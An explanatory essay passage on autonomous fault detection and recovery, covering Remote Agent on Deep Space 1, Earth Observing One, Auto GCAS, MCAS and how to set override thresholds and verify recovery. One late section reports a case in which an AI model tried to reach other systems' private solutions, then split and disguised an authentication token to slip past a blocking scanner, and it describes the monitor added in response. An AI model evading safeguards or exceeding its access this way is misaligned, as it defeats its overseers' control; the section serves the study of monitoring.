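The repair also improves the diagnosis. If the sensor now shows normal flow, it works, and valve A was stuck. If it still reads zero, either the sensor has failed or both valves have stuck shut. The probability that the sensor has failed is about 99.6% if the valves fail independently. But if ice in the fuel makes B stick half the time when A does, the two explanations are about equally likely, and a program that assumed independence would still put the probability of sensor failure at about 99.6%.

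The diagnosis also depends on the model being complete. An empty fuel tank would also give two zero readings. If engineers had left the tank out of the model, the program would probably diagnose a sensor fault and keep running an engine with no fuel.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA tested Livingstone in space as part of Remote Agent, a program that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands. Remote Agent instead accepted goals, such as taking navigation pictures for an hour a day and running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. It had three main parts:

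- The planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks, which took it 50 to 90 minutes.
- The executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the ordinary flight software.
- Livingstone followed the commands and sensor readings, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs.

Remote Agent handled faults at two levels. If the camera failed to switch on, for instance, Livingstone might recommend resending the command or resetting a device while the plan continued. If every repair failed, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and reported what no longer worked to the planner. The planner wrote a new plan for whatever goals it could still achieve. The standby state gave the slower planner time to work, much as safe mode gives engineers on the ground time to respond.

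The experiment used simulated faults that Remote Agent could not distinguish from real ones. In the main scenario, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on, and Remote Agent had to write a new plan with the camera left running. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) also describes two other faults the team prepared, a communication failure on the spacecraft's data bus and a thruster valve stuck shut. A real anomaly had put Deep Space 1 into safe mode on 6 May, before the experiment began, and engineers needed about a week to recover from it.

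People were ready to intervene throughout the experiment. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. Tests had shown that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team wrote a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened.

### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. It wrote a plan, responded to the stuck camera switch, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team could see that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop on schedule. The spacecraft was healthy and most of Remote Agent was still running, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team collected diagnostic data and sent a command to end the run at 4:10 p.m., according to Space Daily (1999).

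The cause was a timing error between two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. One thread checked for a new event and, if there was none, slept until the next one arrived. In flight, an event arrived after the check but before the thread fell asleep, so the thread missed it. The other thread was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping thread could send, so neither could continue, which is called a deadlock.

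The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this error, as Space Daily also reported. If those runs had matched flight conditions, the team could have been 95% confident that the error occurred in less than about one run in 1,000. But the order in which threads run depends on small details of the computer and its workload, and these differed in space.

Remote Agent could not repair this fault because its model covered the spacecraft but not its own software threads. It could work around a broken camera switch but could not detect that its executive was stuck. A simple test of whether the software was running might also have missed the problem, since much of the software was still running. The team noticed because they knew when the engine should have stopped. An unattended spacecraft would need something outside the executive to check that planned events happen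 on time, such as a timer that expires when one fails to occur.

Engineers found the cause by Tuesday afternoon and wrote a patch. Overnight, they designed and tested a new six-hour scenario. Deep Space 1's managers agreed to run the scenario but refused the patch, because it had not been tested enough and the error seemed unlikely to recur in six hours. During the Friday run, a message about the ion engine went missing, and Remote Agent's record of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the experiment met the remaining 30% of its objectives.

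The experiment met all its objectives, but these were abilities to demonstrate, such as replanning after a failure. None set a target for how long Remote Agent should run without help, and its longest run ended in a fault that only people could fix.

### What formal analysis found

Two years before the flight, NASA researchers had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used a model checker. This program explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software, including rare orders that may not occur in a test.

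In April and May 1997, the researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model and found five errors. Four came from threads interacting in unexpected orders. In one, a thread could check for an event and then miss one that arrived just before it went to sleep. The researchers proposed a standard fix that prevents any other thread from running between the check and the sleep. Checking each model took at most 20 seconds, but building the models took 12 person-weeks.

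After the 1997 study, programmers made the same mistake in new code for a different subsystem, and that code ran in flight. Nobody repeated the analysis on the new code, because the study was meant to evaluate the method and the researchers lacked the resources to check the whole executive.

After the deadlock, the researchers tested whether their method could have caught it. They received the code on Friday without being told where the error was. One group read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and another built a model from them. By Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. However, the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise shows that the method could confirm a suspicion quickly, but it doesn't show that the method would have found the error in the whole program without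 hints.

In the months before the flight, a review board considered 66 proposed changes to Remote Agent and rejected 18, including 6 of the last 10. Nayak and colleagues explain that each correction altered a system that had already passed many tests, and there was less and less time to repeat those tests. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and avoid the conditions that would trigger it. A system that rewrites its own software during a mission would also have to choose between fixing a bug and avoiding it, with fewer ways to test the fix.

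### The Autonomous Sciencecraft

A later NASA program, the Autonomous Sciencecraft software, spent much more time in space. From 2003, it ran on Earth Observing One, a satellite that photographed the Earth. The software looked for events such as floods and volcanic eruptions in the images and scheduled more pictures of them. In *Safe Agents in Space*, Tran, Chien and colleagues describe a design in which each layer checks the commands from the layer above. A planner revised the schedule over tens of minutes, an executor expanded it into commands over seconds, and the satellite's original flight software could reject any command that would endanger the satellite.

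The engineers listed possible hazards and added every safeguard they could reasonably build. For example, one of the satellite's instruments could overheat if left on for more than 19 minutes. Operators checked that each command to switch an instrument on had a matching command to switch it off. The planner scheduled both commands together, the executor sent an "off" command if the instrument stayed on too long, and the flight software could shut it down as a last resort.

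Tran and colleagues report four anomalies in detail:

| Date | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | A clock bug made a successful image-processing step look like a failure | Blocked one later analysis and removed another from the schedule |
| July 2004 | The model required a correct transmitter voltage before the transmitter was on | Refused to start a data transmission, and kept the stored images |
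| January 2005 | Operators switched on the transmitter for an unscheduled contact | Removed the next scheduled contact from the plan |
| February 2005 | A busy processor delayed the report that an instrument cover had closed | Sent the command to close the cover again |

No hardware had failed in any of these cases. The software's information about the satellite was wrong, out of date or misleading, so the software responded to problems that did not exist. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often false diagnoses occur, but Tran and colleagues say errors in the model were the most common type of anomaly. The project had no realistic test version of the satellite, and its simulator always showed the transmitter's voltage as if the transmitter were switched on.

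The layers protected the satellite and its data, but put that protection ahead of completing the mission. In July, the executor kept the images until it received confirmation that they had reached the ground, so operators could start the transmission by hand without losing any of them. Without operators, the same rule would have blocked every later transmission, because the voltage could not be right until the transmitter was on.

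Engineers solved both transmitter problems by deleting the constraint that caused them. They could do this safely because they understood why the constraint was wrong. A system that deleted its own constraints whenever they caused problems would eventually delete one it needed.

A newer version of Livingstone began flying on the satellite in late 2004. It could detect faults but not respond to them, and it was not running during any of the four anomalies. Its model covered the satellite but, like Remote Agent's, left out the planner and the executor, so it would not have detected a fault inside those programs.

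### Language models as repairers

Livingstone can reason only about what engineers put into its model. Language models contain much general knowledge about machines and software, so they might diagnose faults that nobody modelled. In *LLMSat*, Maranto (2024) tested a language model as the high-level controller of a simulated spacecraft in the game *Kerbal Space Program*. One reason he gives is that people must build the knowledge in symbolic systems by hand. His case study sent the spacecraft to Saturn's moon Enceladus and included basic operations, advanced operations and an unachievable goal.

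Maranto found that the language models of the time planned less well as missions became more complex. Better prompting helped, as did choosing carefully how much authority to give the model over the spacecraft. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is now a historical baseline. The advice about authority doesn't depend on the model's skill in the same way, since Earth Observing One also relied on limits that its planner could not override.

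Livingstone will not overlook any explanation that its model contains, and engineers can inspect the model to see which explanations it leaves out. A language model can draw on general knowledge and may suggest the right cause of an unusual fault, but no one can list the causes it would fail to consider. Designers can combine the two by having a language model propose explanations and a conventional model reject any that contradict the sensor readings. The conventional model can test a proposal only if it covers the fault in question.

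False records like those on Earth Observing One can also mislead language-model agents. An agent on a long task keeps notes about what it has done. If it misreads a message and writes down that a backup succeeded, it may later delete the original files because of that note. The agent can catch the mistake by checking whether the backup exists, but not by rereading the note.

### How a repair can do harm

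In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) question whether AI should repair critical infrastructure, such as power and water networks, without human approval. They argue that in a truly new situation an AI system may fail to act, fall back on a rigid routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They accept full automation for actions that must happen in milliseconds, such as balancing the load on a power grid, but want a person to give approval before the system restores or reconfigures a service.

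Sharma and Pursiainen's paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. But the two spacecraft programs showed milder forms of the first and third problems, when Remote Agent's executive froze and when Earth Observing One repeated its command to close the cover. Neither program used a learned model, so these weaknesses are not unique to modern AI. Their solution won't work for a system that nobody can reach, but they also describe an arrangement in which people set goals and safety limits in advance and the AI acts only within them.

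A repair can cause a new problem even when the diagnosis is right. On Deep Space 1, the mechanisms that aimed the engine and the solar panels shared an electronics board. Resetting the board could restore communication with the engine's mechanism, but it also interrupted control of the panels. Bernard and colleagues conclude that a recovery system has to account for the whole schedule, not just the broken part. However, Livingstone gains much of its speed by looking only one step ahead.

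Repairs also use up reserves. Some spacecraft valves use a small explosive charge and can change position only once, so a false diagnosis can use up a valve the spacecraft will need later. Suppose a spacecraft has three spare fuel paths and each repair uses one. If real faults occur at random, with an average of two per mission, the spares are enough in about 86% of missions. If false diagnoses trigger another two repairs on average, the figure falls to about 43%.

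Changes also accumulate over a long mission. If 20 components can each run on either a main or a backup unit, there are more than a million configurations, and engineers will have tested only a few of them. After several repairs, the spacecraft will probably be in a configuration they never tested. The model may still describe each part correctly but miss a problem that appears only when two backups run together. The system then bases its next diagnosis on a less reliable model.

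### Small repertoires and reversible steps

Defenders of self-correction can answer many of these objections by limiting what the system may do. Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent was not fundamentally different from ordinary fault protection, which also acts on the spacecraft's current state without waiting for orders. They also argue that engineers can predict Remote Agent's behaviour within bounds and gain confidence in it through testing. Their argument is more convincing for Livingstone's repairs than for the planner, which could produce command sequences nobody had seen before.

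A small repertoire narrows those bounds. If a system has ten repair commands and may use up to three in a row, there are 1,110 possible sequences, and engineers could simulate all of them from many starting states. They could also leave out commands that are dangerous in any state. However, the repertoire will have no repair for some faults, so the system still needs a safe state to fall back on.

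Reversible steps reduce the cost of a wrong diagnosis. Let *c* be the probability that the diagnosis is right, *g* the value that a correct repair restores, and *h* the harm that a mistaken one does. A repair is worth trying when

*c* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

Suppose restoring the lost function is worth 30 points. If a mistaken repair is easy to undo and loses 2 points, the system should try it whenever the diagnosis has more than about a 6% chance of being right. If the repair is irreversible and a mistake would lose 90 points, the diagnosis needs at least a 75% chance of being right. The 67% diagnosis in the valve example would justify the first repair but not the second.

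Livingstone can take some account of this, because it chooses the repair with the lowest cost, and engineers set the costs. They can assign a much higher cost to using a one-use valve than to using an ordinary valve that opens and closes repeatedly. Williams and Nayak's example is an engine failure on Cassini, where the best repair fires only the two one-use valves needed to reach the spare engine and saves the rest. The cost also has to reflect how much of the mission remains, since a spare is worth more in the second year than in the last week.

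Repeating a command can be safer still. When Earth Observing One sent a second command to close a cover that was already closed, nothing happened. Designers can write many commands to set a state ("cover closed") instead of making a change ("turn the motor ten times"). If a false diagnosis then leads the system to repeat a command, it loses little more than the time it takes to send it.

Self-correction can work alongside the other crisis modes. A system can first enter a safe state, which protects it while it collects more readings and tests possible repairs against its model. It can then try the reversible repairs, starting with those that use the fewest resources, and return to the safe state if they fail. Remote Agent's standby state worked partly this way. The arrangement gives up speed, so it doesn't suit an orbit insertion, but on a quiet cruise when the system can't reach anyone for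 help, an extra day of diagnosis does almost no harm.

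## When the crisis mode should take over

Whether a crisis mode is designed to stop the system, finish the mission or attempt a repair, something must first detect the emergency. This is difficult on a long mission because most surprising readings are harmless. A trigger that is too sensitive keeps interrupting a healthy system, while one that is not sensitive enough may act too late or not at all.

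### Limits, persistence and mismatch

The simplest trigger is a fixed limit, such as a battery charge of 20%. A monitor starts the crisis mode when a reading crosses the limit. Engineers can verify this check easily, but it does not account for circumstances. If the limit is 1,000 feet above the ground, an aircraft flying level over a plain at 900 feet triggers the crisis mode even though it is in no danger. An aircraft diving at 600 miles per hour may be beyond help at 1,100 feet, before the mode starts.

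A persistence trigger waits until a reading has stayed beyond its limit for some time. If each reading has a 1% chance of a random error, the chance of three errors in a row is one in a million. If a real crisis shows up in 99% of readings, it will show up in three in a row about 97% of the time. Waiting delays the response, however. A monitor that checks ten times a second takes an extra 0.2 seconds to collect three readings, and a car at 20 m/s travels another 4 metres in that time. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the errors are independent. A jammed sensor gives the same wrong value every time, so waiting longer makes a false alarm look more convincing.

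A mismatch trigger compares each reading with a model's prediction, as Livingstone did on Deep Space 1. A battery at 60% is well within its limits, but if the model predicts 80% after six hours of sunlight, something is probably wrong. The monitor can detect the problem long before the charge gets low. But a mistake in the model can also cause a mismatch, as happened when Earth Observing One did not start its transmitter.

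Runtime assurance combines a model with a limit, because its monitor checks the system's predicted path against a safety boundary.

### How likely a crisis has to be

Let *p* be the probability of a crisis, given everything the monitor has measured. A needless override costs *C*, and a missed crisis costs *L*. Overriding then costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average and not overriding costs *pL*, so the crisis mode should take over when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

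*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a needless safe mode would lose a cruising spacecraft two days, and a missed crisis would lose it the remaining five years of its mission. The spacecraft should then enter safe mode whenever the probability of a real crisis exceeds about 0.1%, even if the alarm is almost certainly false. During an orbit insertion with only one chance, a needless stop could do nearly as much harm as a missed crisis, so the threshold rises toward 50%.

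The formula holds only if the override always works. If it prevents the loss in only a fraction *e* of real crises, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *eL*). With *C* at 1 and *L* at 99, an override that always works should take over when the probability of a crisis reaches 1%, while one that works half the time should wait until about 2%.

Hobbs and colleagues compare two machines with opposite priorities. A lift's doors should almost never fail to detect a person standing between them, and false alarms matter less because people can usually take the stairs. A fighter aircraft's collision-avoidance system must very rarely raise false alarms, because an unnecessary manoeuvre can ruin the mission.

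### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if crises are rare. Suppose a crisis is under way in 1 of every 10,000 checks. The monitor detects 99% of crises and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary checks. In ten million checks:

- There are 1,000 crises, and the monitor detects 990 of them.
- There are 9,999,000 ordinary checks, and the monitor raises 9,999 false alarms.

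About 91% of the monitor's overrides are therefore needless. But the probability of a crisis is 9% after an alarm, compared with 0.01% before it. That is high enough to justify an override whenever missing a crisis would do more than about ten times as much harm as a needless override.

The false-alarm rate per check can also be misleading. If the monitor checks ten times a second, a 0.1% rate means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, and few missions could continue with that many interruptions. On a spacecraft, each needless safe mode also requires a recovery that has to succeed without help.

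Adding a second monitor, and overriding only when both signal a crisis, can help considerably. If the monitors' errors are independent, the system detects about 98% of crises, and only about 1% of its overrides are unnecessary. But if a tenth of the false alarms come from a cause that affects both monitors, such as a shared power supply, about half of the overrides are still unnecessary.

### Auto GCAS

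The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a standard recovery and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

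In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor told him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

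The system has three main requirements. In Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account of the rescue, they appear in this order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and keep close formation without interruption.
3. Prevent collisions.

The collision-avoidance system puts preventing collisions last among its priorities because pilots can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb when no collision was imminent, would probably lead pilots to do so. They would then lose all the protection the system could have given later. If a pilot has a 1% chance of needing that protection, losing it is enough to make *C* at least 1% of *L*, and the threshold about 1%.

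Before Auto GCAS, engineers added six manual warning systems to the F-16. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these often warned pilots too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The warnings also failed because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them.

### Waiting until the last moment

To find out how late the system should act, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated the timing and their anxiety. The designers used these flights to choose a margin of 1.5 seconds, as Koltai, Ho and colleagues describe in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*.

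The 1.5 seconds end at the last moment when a recovery would still just clear the ground, not at impact. The student's F-16 was falling at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so the margin would be about 1,400 feet of altitude at that rate. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) call this margin the "nuisance budget" in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, and point out that earlier efforts had measured nuisance by height above the ground. A time margin adjusts automatically to speed, while a fixed margin of 1,400 feet would be far too large in a shallow descent.

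Waiting also improves the diagnosis. Hobbs and colleagues describe a fly-up as nuisance-free if it comes after an alert pilot would have pulled up. By then, the pilot's failure to act is evidence that the pilot is unconscious or disoriented, so *p* is much higher than it was a few seconds earlier. The delay gives up little safety until the aircraft is about to leave the recoverable set.

An unattended aircraft could use the same method if its normal controller behaved predictably. For example, if the controller always turns away from terrain at least five seconds before the last safe moment, the lack of a turn with two seconds left is strong evidence of a failure. That evidence is much weaker if the controller sometimes waits until two seconds are left.

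The margin has to cover errors in the prediction as well. Suppose the estimate of the last safe moment has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The override would come too late in about 0.13% of crises with a 1.5-second margin, and in about 16% with a 0.5-second margin. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between a normal setting and one for low flying, whose smaller buffers reduce both interruptions and protection.

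The requirement to do no harm also prevents some overrides. Auto GCAS must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for instance, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore included checks for single points of failure. Similar systems can check for readings outside a reasonable range and for a missing "heartbeat", a regular signal that a component is working.

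### What the record shows

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground, but Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design target based on past accidents.

People can also disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves of F-22 fighters, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts one. In one disputed case, in 2016, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center judged that he probably would not have noticed the danger without the alert.

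Tests of the system included 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights, and Shapiro reports no failures among them. If those trials were independent and representative, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But the test aircraft made about 16 fly-ups per flight, so the result gives little evidence of how often the system would act needlessly on an ordinary flight.

A test of ground-collision avoidance software for light aircraft measured needless activations more directly. Researchers used recorded data from more than 8,000 flights to check when the software would have taken over. That version prevented 98.5% of collisions in a separate evaluation. But it would have taken over needlessly on more than 30% of the recorded flights, especially near airports, so preventing most collisions does not guarantee that a threshold is usable.

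The saves support a late, well-tested override, but they don't show that 1.5 seconds is the right margin for a system without a pilot, because the designers chose it partly based on pilots' reactions. With no pilot to annoy or to switch the system off, a somewhat earlier override might be better, as long as the manoeuvre didn't endanger anyone else.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A needless override could crash the Boeing 737 MAX. When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air appeared too steep, the MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

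On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The software pushed the nose down, the pilots used their trim switches to bring it back up, and the software pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, a false reading from the same type of sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

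The false reading on the Lion Air flight was steady, so a persistence trigger would not have helped, but a comparison with the other sensor would have revealed the error at once. MCAS could move the stabilizer at most about 2.5 degrees per activation, but the total had no effective limit because MCAS could start again after the pilots had used their switches. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, stays inactive if they disagree too much, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

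The designers had treated *C* as small when it was large. If one needless activation in ten destroys the aircraft, *C* is at least a tenth of *L*, so the software should act only when the probability of a stall is above 9%. One sensor's reading could not show that a stall was that likely if false readings were more than ten times as common as real stalls.

The revised design works because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A disagreement between two sensors shows that there is a fault, but not which sensor is wrong. An unattended aircraft that needed the override to survive would therefore need a third sensor, or a different kind of measurement such as airspeed, to determine which reading to use.

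### A real alarm with the wrong diagnosis

The threshold determines when to override normal operation but not what to do next. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over, normally a safe way to clear the lane, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

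A more sensitive collision detector would have changed nothing, since the alarm was right. The error lay in treating one diagnosis as certain. Suppose *s* is the probability that someone is under the car, *H* is the harm of moving in that case, and *B* is the cost of blocking the road for no reason. The car should stay where it is when

*s* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If *H* is 10,000 times *B*, the car should stay put unless the chance of a person underneath is below about 0.01%. Before moving after any collision with an unclear cause, it would need positive evidence that the space under it was empty. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the following month to change how they responded after a collision.

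Staying put can also be wrong, for instance on a railway crossing. The designer has to compare the harm each response would do under each plausible diagnosis, as in the earlier example of two valves and one flow sensor.

### When the description of the limits is wrong

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system can work as intended. For driverless cars, engineers write down an "operational design domain", which may restrict the car to certain roads, weather and times of day. A monitor can compare current conditions with this description, but the description may be wrong.

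Suppose a delivery drone's envelope allows wind up to 15 m/s. If the drone drifts off course in a 20 m/s wind, it is probably because the wind exceeds that limit. If it drifts in a 10 m/s wind, it may have a weak motor, or the engineers may have set the limit using lighter parcels.

| | The drone flies as predicted | The drone drifts off course |
|---|---|---|
| **Wind within the stated limit** | Normal operation | The drone has a fault, or the limit is too high |
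| **Wind above the stated limit** | The limit may be too low | The drone is probably outside its envelope |

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers need methods to distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model of that envelope is inaccurate. They say that neither ordinary runtime monitors nor methods for detecting unfamiliar data were designed to do this. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, so it doesn't measure how often either problem occurs.

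The distinction matters because engineers usually calculate the fallback's recoverable set from a model too. The fallback may still bring back a drone that has left a correctly described envelope. But if the model has the wrong parcel weight, the fallback may also miscalculate how far the drone needs to descend or turn.

Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor detecting that a car no longer slows down as quickly as it should. That alone doesn't show whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Braking gently on a dry, empty road could help narrow down the cause. If the car slows normally, the earlier problem may have been ice. If it still slows too little, the brakes may be worn or the car may be heavier than the value in its model. Meanwhile, the car can plan for the weakest braking it has measured.

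A system might also adjust its model after repeated false alarms, but this can hide a real fault. If a bearing heats up by one degree a month and the monitor treats each month's temperature as the new normal, a mismatch trigger may never fire. An upper limit that the system cannot change would still catch the overheating. For faults that build up slowly, the system therefore needs both an adjustable model and some fixed limits.

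### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Each of an AI agent's actions can look ordinary even when together they lead to something its operators would forbid. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case from limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. While working on a problem, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. In its comments to the user, the model openly described this as a way around the scanner.

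OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

A sequence of steps can be more informative than any one step, by Bayes' rule. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 involves an attempt to get around a safeguard, and a certain step is three times as likely in such a session as in an ordinary one. One such step raises the probability of an attempt to only 0.03%, but five raise it to about 2.4% if each is independent evidence. If a missed attempt is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, the monitor should pause the session once the probability passes about 1%, so it should pause after the five steps but not after one.

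Long sessions also give the monitor more chances to be wrong. If it reviews a session 1,000 times and has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt about 63% of harmless sessions.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The misses included an attempt to log in to other computers without a good reason, and a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it had not timed out.

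OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for this test. It chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved, so the replay couldn't measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it is still tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access, but use was limited and a rare event might not occur in that time.

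The design also relies on a user to correct false alarms. Without a user, a false alarm would end the mission unless designers let the agent pause and then continue with fewer permissions, such as access to its own files but not to the network. Letting it continue this way would lower *C* and make an earlier override worthwhile.

### Measurements that would settle the timing

A designer who wants to know how early to override needs to measure both kinds of error at several margins. Let *m* be the margin, *F*(*m*) the number of needless overrides per hour, *N* the number of crises per hour, and *M*(*m*) the fraction of crises in which the override comes too late. The average cost per hour is

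*F*(*m*) × *C* + *N* × *M*(*m*) × *L*

The best margin minimizes this total. The table uses the timing errors from the aircraft example and made-up values for the rest, with one crisis in 100,000 hours, *C* = 1 and *L* = 1,000.

| Margin | Needless overrides per 1,000 hours | Crises missed | Cost per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.1 | 16% | 1.7 |
| 1.5 s | 1 | 0.13% | 1.0 |
| 3 s | 20 | Almost none | 20 |

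The middle margin is best here. If *L* were only 100, the shortest would be best, at a cost of about 0.26.

Engineers can measure needless overrides safely by running the monitor without giving it control and recording when it would have acted. To show with 95% confidence that needless overrides happen less than once in 10,000 hours, they would need about 30,000 hours of ordinary operation without one.

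Missed crises are harder to measure because real ones are rare. Even if the system had handled 12 out of 12, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it handles at least about 78% of crises. They therefore have to create faults in simulators and test vehicles, starting the fallback at different times to see when it begins to fail. If the people who built the monitor also choose the faults, they will tend to test the ones they already had in mind. A separate team that keeps its list secret until the test would give a better estimate of how the monitor handles surprises.

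## Whether recovery can be verified

A crisis mode that starts at the right moment still has to return the system to a working state. Verification means producing evidence that the system's behaviour meets its specification, which is harder for recovery than for normal operation. It gets harder as the system gains more freedom to correct itself, because each extra choice adds behaviour that engineers need to check.

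### Damaged starts and rarely used code

Before a normal engine burn, engineers know roughly how fast a spacecraft is turning, how full its battery is and how warm its parts are. After a failed burn, any of these may be unusual. If engineers choose just five values each for spin rate, battery charge, temperature and the movement of fuel in the tanks, they have 625 starting states to test.

The sensors may also be damaged, and false readings may cause a recovery program that otherwise works to make things worse. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests with each sensor failing in several ways.

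Recovery code seldom runs, and the operation it protects may be rare too. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reports that the NEAR spacecraft had fired its main engine only once in flight before the burn that failed. The first firing produced a jolt like the one that later stopped the engine, but nobody recognised its importance.

Engineers also need to decide what counts as a correct recovery. Leahy and colleagues note that less work has been done on specifying reasonable behaviour for a system that can no longer do what its designers wanted. A drone with a failed motor, for example, may be unable to keep to both its route and its height limit, so someone has to decide beforehand which to give up. Official standards offered little help when Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) reviewed them in *Towards a Framework for Certification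 of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Most contained little about autonomy or uncertainty, and engineers could not yet turn the written rules into formal specifications that verification tools could check.

### How freedom multiplies the cases

A system with ten fixed responses gives engineers ten cases to check. If it can build its own response by choosing each of five steps from ten actions, they have 10⁵, or 100,000, cases to check.

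Each case may also need testing from every starting state. With the 625 states above, the fixed design needs 6,250 simulations and the free one needs 62.5 million. At one second per simulation, testing takes less than two hours for the fixed design and almost two years for the free one. Allowing a sixth step would raise the free design's testing time to almost 20 years.

The number of sequences can overstate the work of verification, because different sequences may have the same result. If each action turns on one of ten switches and the order doesn't matter, the 100,000 sequences lead to only 637 configurations. A verification tool that recognises duplicates can skip most of the cases.

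In a damaged machine, however, order and timing often matter. NEAR fired its thrusters to stop unwanted rotation. In the investigators' reconstruction, the thrusters stayed enabled for a few seconds after one of these firings, and the control software used them to turn the spacecraft back toward the Sun, which restored some of the rotation.

Random testing doesn't solve the problem either. If one sequence in 100,000 is disastrous, 10,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of finding it. But a planner doesn't choose at random, so if an error in its model makes the disastrous sequence look like the best repair, the planner will choose that sequence every time.

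### Model checking an agent's decisions

Model checking, which NASA's researchers used on parts of Remote Agent, can also check the component that makes a system's decisions. Dennis and colleagues use it this way and leave the control of motors and valves for separate analysis. Their decision-maker is a rational agent, a program with an explicit list of beliefs, goals and plans. It might have a belief that a fuel line has burst and a plan to open the valve to another line.

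Engineers would usually like to prove that nothing bad ever happens, which logicians write as

□ ¬bad

The box means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues prove a more modest property,

□ *B* ¬bad

where *B* stands for what the agent believes. If this holds, the agent never knowingly chooses something unsafe. The proof has four steps:

1. Engineers list everything the agent's sensors could report to it.
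2. The model checker tries all combinations of these reports, whether or not they are likely to occur together.
3. It looks for any case in which the agent chooses an action that it believes to be unsafe.
4. Engineers combine the result with their separate analysis of what the control system does when it receives each command.

The second step is valuable for recovery because it includes the strange combinations of readings that a fault can produce. It also makes the search large, since twelve yes-or-no readings have 4,096 combinations at one moment and about 69 billion over three.

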